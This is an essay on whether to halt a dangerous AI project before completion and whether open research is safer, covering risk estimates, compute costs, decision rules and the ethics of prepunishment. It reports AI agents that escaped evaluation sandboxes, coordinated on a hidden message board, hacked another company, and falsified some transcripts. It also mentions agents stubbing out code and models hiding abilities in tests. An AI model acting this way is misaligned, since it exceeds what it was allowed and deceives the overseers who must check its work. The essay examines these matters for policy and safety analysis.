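# Whether to stop the creator of a dangerous AI before it is finished, and whether open research is safer

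## The question and a case to judge

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a preemptive stop is any act that halts a project before it is complete, whether by persuasion, court order, withdrawal of computing power or force. Interest in such stops arises because some researchers think a capable enough AI system could permanently escape human control. The law usually responds after harm occurs, but after a permanent loss of control there might be nobody able to respond. Opponents argue that the developer of an unfinished system has not yet hurt anyone, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe are a poor basis for taking away anyone's liberty or property.

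A separate dispute is whether AI research should be secret. Some people think it is safer when researchers show outsiders their work, because outsiders notice mistakes. Others reply that publishing the work gives dangerous tools to anyone who wants them.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone can think that all AI research should be open and still deny that anyone may force a secretive developer to quit. Someone can also think a project is dangerous enough to halt even if its developer publishes all the code, since publication does not by itself make a system safe.

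Evidence connects the two questions. A developer who refuses to let outsiders look gives them a weak reason to suspect the project and want it stopped. The reason is weak because developers also commonly keep quiet to protect trade secrets or prevent theft. The same refusal makes a stop harder to justify, because its supporters have little evidence to show a judge, a legislature or the public. Like the developer, they would be asking others to take their claims on trust.

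Disclosure might also serve as a milder remedy than a stop, and the heads of two leading AI companies have moved some way towards it. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. These promises cover only the companies that made them, so they don't bind someone working alone on rented machines.

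### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at practically all intellectual work, though usage varies a good deal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is arguably lower. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, summarised in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, some said that AGI already exists.

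Superintelligence means an AI system far better than humans at practically all intellectual work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues describe it as more capable than large organisations of people in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026). One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it stayed theoretical for half a century. Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

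Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It differs from misuse, where a system does what a malicious person asks. Misalignment matters here mainly because it makes loss of control more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

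### Why some researchers expect catastrophe and others do not

The pessimistic argument runs roughly as follows. Machine ability is not limited to the human level, and AI that speeds up AI research may pass that level quickly. A system's aims emerge from training rather than being written in by its developers, and engineers cannot reliably identify them by inspecting the finished network. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and more control. *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as saying that getting more power is a sensible subgoal for more or less anything. A system with the wrong aims and far more ability than its makers could then take control from them, and they would not get a second try.

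Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the most extreme conclusion from premises of this sort. They argue in a book, summarised in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, is more measured. He sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

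A recent incident supports part of this argument. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem. This is good evidence that capable systems will use means their makers never authorised. It is much weaker evidence that such systems would seek lasting power over people, the step that turns a damaging failure into a catastrophe.

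Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument, and some doubt that AI will advance so quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient (11.25 combined). But they note that self-reinforcing growth usually meets frictions and flattens into an S-shaped curve, and they leave open the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's. In the Cybernews survey, more than half of the respondents thought AGI would require a technological breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would.

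Others doubt that loss of control is the right thing to fear. Of the Cybernews respondents, 37.9% named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown and thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", as quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). His view matters for preemptive stops because a power to halt AI projects is a form of central control.

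Silk, a philosopher of science, complains instead that the warnings are too vague. He wrote in 2023 that Hinton and Yudkowsky never gave a clear picture of how the world gets from a chatbot to a disaster. The incidents of 2026 have shown some of the early steps, but the later ones remain conjecture, and even people who take the danger seriously picture them differently. Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members' proposals ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had different futures in mind. In one, AI becomes a much stronger version of today's systems and stays mostly inside computers. In another, it runs factories and robots but still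 reasons in terms people can follow. In the most extreme, people can no longer understand what it is doing at all.

A minority view is that alignment would not remove the danger. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. He thinks an AGI with exactly the intended aims would inherit the problem. His evidence is evolutionary (horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, humans about 300,000) and is weak evidence about any particular machine.

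#### What the estimates amount to

Concern about extinction from AI extends beyond the fringe. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of researchers and public figures signed in 2023, ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People who agree that the risk deserves attention still disagree about how large it is.

In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI specialists. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.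 The gap indicates that a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A December 2024 survey, reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, has a median of 10%, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above.

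Named individuals often give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no time limit stated, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

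These numbers deserve less weight than they usually get. They cover different periods, and some are estimates of the risk if governments do nothing, while others let respondents assume that governments will step in. The Harvard audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend an evening on extinction are presumably worried already. Kauk put the survey question to 241 AI language models and got an answer near 10%, but he warns that the models are probably repeating published polls, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

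The surveys support the claim that a substantial share of experts in the field think the risk is far too large to ignore, but a count of opinions cannot settle how large it is. The surveys also don't measure the risk from any single project. A researcher can put the general risk at 10% and still expect a given developer's system to come to nothing.

### Preemption, prevention and punishment

Writers on the ethics of war distinguish preemption, which is striking first to stop an attack that is about to happen, from prevention, which is striking first to stop one that may come at some later, indefinite time. The just war tradition has generally tolerated preemption and condemned prevention, partly because almost any rival might eventually become a threat. The phrase "preemptive stop" covers both kinds of act, so one has to ask which kind each case involves.

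Nearness in time may be the wrong test of preemption. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that preemption differs from prevention in how certain the coming violation of rights is, and suggests that many writers have focused on imminence because people are generally biased towards the near. The two tests can give different answers for AI. A developer may announce that a system will be finished in a few weeks, which sounds imminent, but the finished system might fail or run for years without incident. On Vergara's test, a close deadline does not make a stop preemptive unless there is also strong reason to expect the wrong itself. The deadline still matters because, if lost control can never be regained, the last chance to act may come well before anyone can be certain.

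Halting a project also differs from punishing a person, because punishment expresses blame and presupposes an offence. An inspector can close an unsafe building site without calling the builder a criminal, and switching off rented computers leaves their user free. In practice the two can overlap, since an arrest also halts a project, and a person who loses years of work will probably experience the halt as a penalty. The distinction still matters because a reason good enough to stop the work may be far too weak to justify a prison sentence.

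### An invented case

In this invented case, a developer who works alone rents computing power from a commercial provider. The developer announces that a system able to automate AI research, designing and training new AI systems without human help, will be ready in eight weeks. Outside researchers ask to examine it, and the developer refuses. The developer means no harm and sincerely believes the system is safe. Nobody else has seen the code, training data or test results, so nobody else knows whether the announcement is accurate, exaggerated or false.

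A small experiment by Conitzer bears on whether such a developer is realistic. As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI system, in one prompt without technical detail, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The system did so unaided, and when he asked for improvements it tried many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still poor, because quality depends heavily on scale and an ordinary user gets little computing power. That limit is the obvious reason to doubt a lone developer's announcement today, but it may not last. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. However, the trend could slow, and the estimate is for running AI systems, not training new ones.

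Two variants change one feature each. In the first, the developer is a company with a thousand staff that makes the same announcement and refusal just as sincerely. A company can afford far more computing power and can have its own staff check the work. Its employees may also object in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A halt would put many people out of work, including some with no say in the project.

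In the second variant, the lone developer publishes everything as the work proceeds, including code, data, test results and open weights (a trained model's parameters in a form that anyone can download and alter). Others can then see what the system is without guessing. But no one can recall the copies, and a stranger could finish the work after the developer had stopped.

### The judgements to make

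The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For instance, if the system is almost certainly harmless, there is no need to ask who may use force against it.

1. How dangerous is the unfinished system, and how sure can outsiders be when they have little beyond the developer's own word?
2. May anyone punish or restrain the developer for harm not yet done, whether as prepunishment (punishing a person for an offence before it happens) or because the developer has, by building the system, lost the right not to be harmed in the course of preventing the threat?
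3. May private individuals use force if they believe that the authorities will not act in time?
4. Which lawful means could halt the work, and could any of them take effect within eight weeks?
5. What would a stop in this case permit others to do later, to projects that are less dangerous or merely unpopular?
6. If the developer accepted outside review, would the reviewers catch a dangerous mistake?
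7. Which parts of the work should the developer publish, and which should stay unpublished?
8. Could rules secure the benefits of openness without spreading the dangerous details, and would research under such rules be safer than research in secret?

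## Judging how dangerous an unfinished system is

Whether the lone developer's announcement deserves alarm depends first on whether one person could build such a system. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates this number for many models and scores their ability on its Epoch Capabilities Index.

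| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Approximate rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | $30 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $700 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | $93 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $8 million |

The last column uses a formula from Epoch AI, which divides the FLOP by the number one chip performs in an hour and multiplies the result by the hourly price of a chip. The column assumes, for illustration, that each chip sustains 40% of a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour.

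These cost estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and developers also use computing power on experiments before the final training run. But an individual's budget is so much smaller that these uncertainties hardly matter. At the same prices, $165,000 would pay for about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1/50 of what Kimi K2.5 took and less than 1/4,000 of what Grok 4 took. Training Kimi K2.5 from scratch within the hypothetical case's eight weeks would take about 3,000 chips running continuously.

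Individuals are also becoming less able to build frontier systems. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

But a lone developer who cannot afford to train a frontier model does not have to start from nothing, because something close to it can be downloaded for free a few months later. Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open to anyone, slightly outscored Grok 4 about six months later, with roughly 1% of the compute if the estimate for Grok 4 is right. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months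 for cybersecurity. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

The lag between open and closed models is also a reason to be less afraid of a downloaded model. Some closed model could probably do the same things months earlier, so if those abilities were enough to automate AI research from end to end, a large company would probably have found out first. A lone developer would need a new idea to overtake the companies. Running a published model with fewer precautions is much easier, and it is more likely to lead to misuse or an accident than to overtaking them. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

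Labour is a separate obstacle, and AI agents have reduced it considerably. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it, while Sumner watched the process and corrected it. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

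Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had a tool that outsiders lacked and some interest in its looking good. The task was also unusually easy to check, because the new program could be compared with the old one and Bun already had a test suite that makes over a million checks. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and at one stage the agents were replacing code that would not compile with empty placeholders. Developers have no such test suite to check whether a new AI system has the aims they intended. The episode is strong evidence that one person with AI agents can now do the work of a small team on a well-specified job, but weak evidence that one person could invent an automated AI researcher.

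In the invented case, the developer has most likely built agents around a downloaded model and is exaggerating what they can do. There is a small chance that the announcement is accurate, and that chance is larger for the company with a thousand staff, which might be able to spend tens of millions of dollars.

### When harm can begin

The hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is a reason to doubt the suggestion in the developer's announcement that nothing can go wrong for eight weeks. In July, OpenAI was using 898 exercises to test how well several models could attack software. The models ran as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have no solution. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another,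 reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. The model behind most of this was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board. More than half of the agents joined the attack.

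Accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' recorded reasoning, think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already work out the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Neither account involves malice, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, while a few declined to take part.

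The behaviour began during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to May 12, and one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Staff rebuilt the affected service, accidentally wiping the message board, and testing resumed. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the cause, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

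The danger depended on both what the model could do and how OpenAI ran it. The tests lacked safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later ran the tests with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, and reports that these could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

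The outside investigators did not check those claims. They spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had restricted them to the events of July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the formal starting date but say they read virtually nothing from before July 7, so the May warnings received no independent review.

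A stop that waited for release would have come too late to prevent this attack. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) had pointed out a year earlier that testing is a form of deployment, because testers must run a model to examine it. For a preemptive stop, it makes sense to call a system finished when it first runs with some means of acting beyond its developer's control, such as a route to the internet. This can happen during training. The lone developer may already have passed that point, on rented machines that nobody else is monitoring.

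OpenAI isolated the model after the incident and reports no effect on its customers' data. The incident is evidence that a system can cause serious but recoverable harm before release, which is a stronger reason to examine projects early than to destroy them early.

### What a warning sign is worth

Outsiders who want to act early have to rely on warning signs, and most projects that look dangerous may be harmless. Suppose 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. About 98% of the projects showing the sign would then be harmless. These figures are invented, but such a sign would be better than anything outsiders now have for judging a project they cannot see.

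Suppose 100 of 100,000 projects are dangerous, and the sign flags 90 of them. If it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless projects, only 90 of the 5,085 flagged projects, or about 1.8%, are dangerous. Someone who takes "90% accurate" to mean that a flagged project is probably dangerous will be wrong about nearly every project they accuse.

If a second, independent check of equal quality is run on the flagged projects, it flags 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones. The probability that a project flagged twice is dangerous is 81/331, or about 24%. Each flag multiplies the odds of danger by 18, because dangerous projects are 18 times as likely as harmless ones to be flagged.

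The starting rate of 1 in 1,000 matters a great deal, and nobody knows what it really is.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | After one flag | After two independent flags | After three independent flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 37% |

The main argument for inspecting projects before stopping them is that it spares most of the harmless ones at a much lower total cost. Suppose an inspection is as accurate as the second check and costs a twentieth as much as a stop. Stopping all 5,085 flagged projects would cost 5,085 units. Inspecting them all and stopping only those flagged again would cost about 585 units, with 254 for the inspections and 331 for the stops. That is almost 90% less, and it would spare about 4,745 harmless projects. However, the inspectors would wrongly clear nine dangerous projects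 that a general stop would have caught. If any one of those nine could end humanity, the saving isn't worth the risk, and it is better to keep all the projects on hold while inspectors look more closely.

The gain from a second check depends heavily on its independence from the first. If the second reviewer reads the same evidence in the same way, the probability stays at 1.8% after a second flag. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If the second reviewer repeats half of the false alarms instead of 5% of them, and flags 95% of the dangerous projects again, two flags raise the probability to only about 3%.

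Such overlap is hard to avoid. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Any two reviewers who relied on those transcripts would have shared the error. Sumner tried to make his reviewing agents more independent by showing them only the changed code, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. This removed one source of shared error, but the reviewers were copies of the same model as the agent that wrote the code and may have missed the same mistakes.

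The lone developer's announcement and refusal to be examined both seem to be signs of danger, but they are far from independent. A developer who was bluffing would also make a grand announcement and would have even more reason to refuse an examination. Logs from the company that rents out the machines would be much better evidence, since they do not come from the developer and outsiders could use them to check whether the project has anywhere near enough computing power to build such a system.

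### Weighing the risk against the cost of a stop

Even a good estimate of the danger is not enough to decide whether to act. A simple rule is to stop a project if p × r × H exceeds C. Here p is the probability that the project causes a catastrophe if left alone, r is the share of that risk that stopping it would remove, and H is the harm the catastrophe would do. C is the total loss from stopping the project, including the developer's lost work, the benefits the system might have brought and the damage to other people's confidence that the authorities will leave them alone.

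People who argue about stops tend to focus on p and H and forget r. If the harm would be 200 times the loss caused by the stop, the stop breaks even when p equals 1/(200 × r).

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Lowest probability of catastrophe that justifies the stop |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 10% |

If every dangerous project ended in catastrophe, one flag (a 1.8% chance that the project is dangerous) would justify a stop that removes 90% of the risk, but a stop that removes only 5% would need two independent flags (24%). The probability of catastrophe, p, must be lower than these percentages because a dangerous project may also fail or do only minor harm.

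The value of r is low when others would soon do the same work. It is even lower if the developer publishes everything, because strangers already have copies. For the thousand-person company, r may be higher because fewer rivals could replace it, but C is higher too. Stopping the secretive individual could therefore pass the test even if stopping either of the other two would fail it.

C also depends on how long the stop lasts. Since the July incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Most such alerts may well be false, but C is so low for a short pause that even a small p justifies it. But the pause reduces risk only if someone uses the time to find out what is wrong.

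#### Whether a large enough harm justifies anything

The obvious objection to the rule is that a huge H outweighs every other consideration. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including future generations, which he puts at 10¹⁶ people on a conservative estimate, raises that to 10 billion. With the largest estimates of future population, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ produces trillions of expected deaths, and crossing the street becomes indefensible because it could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström takes such calculations seriously but does not treat them as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

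A better reply is that stopping a project can also lead to catastrophe. It might hand the work to someone more careless, or end research that would have prevented a different disaster. Let q be the probability that stopping causes a catastrophe of the same size, and let c be the ordinary losses from stopping. The rule is then to stop if (p × r − q) × H > c. As H grows, c stops mattering and the answer depends on whether p × r is larger than q, so a very large H can be a reason not to stop. If p is 1% and r is 0.05, stopping removes a 1 in 2,000 risk of catastrophe, and it is a mistake if it creates a larger one.

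This is also why the tiniest probabilities should carry little weight in practice. If p is one in a billion, nobody has good enough evidence to say whether p × r is larger than q. But if p is 1% and r is near 0.9, a supporter of the stop may well be able to show that q is smaller than p × r, which would make the objection much weaker.

A second worry, which this reply does not address, is that the rule counts losses and harms but does not separately consider what a person is owed. If p × r is far greater than q, the rule would justify very harsh treatment of a developer who means no harm. Passing the break-even test is best understood as a necessary condition for a stop, and it leaves open whether anyone has the right to carry it out.

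Small risks from many projects also add up, so a project can look acceptable by itself and still carry too much risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% across 1,000 projects, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 50,000.

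#### Rules that do without probabilities

Since nobody knows p, some people prefer a precautionary rule that does not need it, such as choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule gives no answer here, because the worst outcome of either action is extinction. Letting the lone developer continue could cause it, and stopping the work could leave us without a defence against some other system that causes it. The only way to break the tie is to ask which action is more likely to lead to extinction.

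Häggström argues for another version, which puts the burden of proof on developers. He thinks they should show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. This is more useful because it gives the task to the people who have the evidence. It still needs a standard, since "small" stands for an unstated probability. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the physicists had met the burden of proof.

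Häggström's own criticism of AI testing makes the burden of proof even harder to meet. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities during testing. If the developer must rule out those possibilities completely, the burden of proof amounts to a ban. A supporter of a ban may accept that, but should then defend the ban openly, including its drawbacks.

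A third way to judge the project without relying on the numbers is to consider consent. The developer would be risking other people's lives without asking them. But if everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affects the whole population. Häggström therefore looks to democratic consent instead, but an election campaign about AI risk would take far longer than eight weeks.

A modest burden of proof works better on that timescale. The lone developer would have to show inspectors how the system's access to the outside world is restricted before running it again with tools or a network connection. If the developer refused, that run would stay on hold, but other work could continue.

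## Whether a person may be punished or restrained for harm not yet done

An order that keeps a single run on hold is a fairly small burden on the lone developer. Officials who feared a catastrophe might want to go further and jail the developer before the system had harmed anyone. Most people would call that unjust, because the developer has not committed the offence. The philosopher Christopher New argued in 1992 that punishing someone before the offence need not be wrong, and the replies to him help distinguish punishing people from merely stopping them.

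### Prepunishment

New's example concerns Algy, a motorist, and Ben, an Alaskan traffic policeman. Both know that Algy will break the speed limit at 10.31 the next morning, on a remote road where radar will record him but police don't patrol. *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (Tomlin 2015) quotes the passage in which Algy radios Ben with an offer. Algy will pay the fixed fine before he speeds if Ben issues it today, but will leave the country and pay nothing if Ben waits until afterwards. New thinks Ben may issue the fine today.

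Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, reduces New's argument to two premises. The first is that punishing someone in advance would not be wrong if we could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that they intended to commit an offence and would commit it. The second is that we might sometimes be that sure. New concedes that we lack such foreknowledge now and may never have it, but he doubts that there is any deeper moral objection.

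An obvious objection is that Algy is still innocent when he pays the fine. Lake, a philosopher at the University of Miami, explains New's reply. New agrees that it is wrong to punish someone for an offence that never takes place, but Algy does commit his offence, a day after the fine. New adds that retributivists, who think punishment is justified because offenders deserve it, have no reason to insist that the offence come first. Tomlin compares this to a customer who pays before the goods arrive.

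Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that Algy can still decide not to speed, and that respecting him as a responsible person means leaving him that chance. New answered that if we know Algy will not change his mind, there is no point in waiting to see whether he does. According to *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012), New also thought it might be more respectful to take Algy at his word than to count on his resolve failing.

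New's answer is hard to fault within the example, but it depends entirely on certainty, which nobody has about the lone developer. In eight weeks the developer might accept an inspection, find a fault or lose interest, and imprisoning the developer today would mean ignoring those possibilities.

New also observed, against Smilansky, that commanders could decorate kamikaze pilots before take-off without insulting their autonomy, and asked why punishment should be different. *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment* suggests that it differs because we usually demand much stronger reasons for harming people than for benefiting them. New further argued that Smilansky's reply protects only human beings, since we punish companies for reasons that have nothing to do with moral agency. If so, the company with a thousand staff has a weaker claim to a last chance than the lone developer.

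*The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* (Statman, 1997) traces the dispute to moral luck, the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on things outside their control. A drunk driver who hits a child gets far more blame than one who happens to meet nobody. Statman thinks New's view no longer seems paradoxical once we see that it rests on rejecting moral luck. But someone who rejects moral luck should go further than New did and allow punishment for bad character before the person has formed any wrongful intention. Tomlin objects that this is no longer prepunishment, because the person is being punished for a present trait and the future crime is only evidence of it. People who would commit murder in circumstances they never face would deserve punishment too. By the same reasoning, a court could jail every programmer who would run a reckless experiment if they had enough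 chips.

#### When the punishment prevents the offence

Fining Algy does not stop him from speeding. Milevski calls this weak prepunishment, because the person can still offend afterwards. Strong prepunishment guarantees that the offence never happens, for instance because officials know exactly how long to detain someone. Retributivists cannot justify the strong form, because they think the offence is what makes punishment deserved, and here there is no offence. The weak form is awkward for them too, because they need the crime to happen in order to justify a practice meant to prevent crime.

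Tomlin adds that anyone who punishes in advance arguably has to know what the person will do both with and without the punishment, and should punish only if the person will offend either way. Otherwise the punishment might itself provoke the offence. A preemptive stop fails this condition whenever it works, because it prevents the offence.

The paradox is therefore unavoidable for AI. Nobody would fine a developer for a future catastrophe and then let the system run, so any stop worth making is of the strong form. If the stop succeeds, no catastrophe happens for which the developer could deserve punishment, and officials may never be able to show that one would have happened.

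Milevski accepts that strong prepunishment is crime prevention and should not be called punishment. He thinks utilitarians, who judge practices by their consequences, can justify it, and he counts that in utilitarianism's favour. But he admits that it could lead to very long detention to prevent a minor offence, and that he has no satisfactory solution to this problem. The worry is different with AI, because the feared harm is enormous but may be very unlikely.

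#### A developer who means no harm

New's argument does not apply to the lone developer, because it covers only people who intend to offend. The developer expects the system to be safe and would presumably stop if convinced otherwise. Lake argues that punishment should in principle make sense to the person punished. Advance punishment could not make sense to someone who neither intends the offence nor foresees it. He also objects that accepting punishment in advance looks like a way to get permission to offend. Even so, he thinks we should certainly prevent a crime if we can, because prevention is separate from punishment.

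Lucia Zedner, a professor of criminal justice at Oxford, distrusts the word "prepunishment" because it makes an uncertain prediction sound like established guilt. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, she says that courts should punish people, even for attempts, only on proof beyond reasonable doubt that they have the necessary intention and will go on to commit the offence. The lone developer has no harmful intention, and on the invented figures used earlier, even two independent warning signs would leave the probability of danger at about 24%.

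### Attempts and preparatory offences

Criminal courts can convict someone of an attempt before any harm is done, if the person intended to commit the offence and did something towards it. In England and Wales the conduct must be "more than merely preparatory", and judges have sometimes applied this strictly. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police had arrested a man carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from the door of a post office. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, requires a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose, which can allow conviction at an earlier stage.

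Alonso Rimo (2021) explains in *Is Prevention Better than Cure?* that punishment traditionally starts at the attempt because it should not begin before the danger does. People who are still preparing also have plenty of time to give up, which is close to Smilansky's point about Algy.

Legislators have made more and more exceptions by creating preparatory offences, which criminalise preparing to cause harm, whether or not the harm follows. In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for terrorism by someone who intends to commit it or help with it. Zedner notes that buying a map or a railway timetable is enough, and that the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

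Spain has gone further in some respects. Keeping a book to talk oneself into committing a terrorist offence can bring up to five years in prison. Since the intended offence may itself be preparatory, Alonso Rimo calls the result "preparation cubed". Someone who owns a container designed for hiding counterfeit money, but has no counterfeit money, could get almost eight years for intending to circulate some.

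Alonso Rimo suspects that such laws really punish people for being dangerous. His suspicion is supported by the fact that the penalties often bear little relation to the act. In Spain, raising funds for a tribute to a terrorist can bring up to 15 years in prison, while glorifying terrorism brings at most three. He also warns that people who already face the full penalty for preparing may see less reason to stop. Setting the same sentence for training a dangerous AI as for releasing it would therefore be a serious mistake, because a developer who had finished training would face no further punishment for releasing it.

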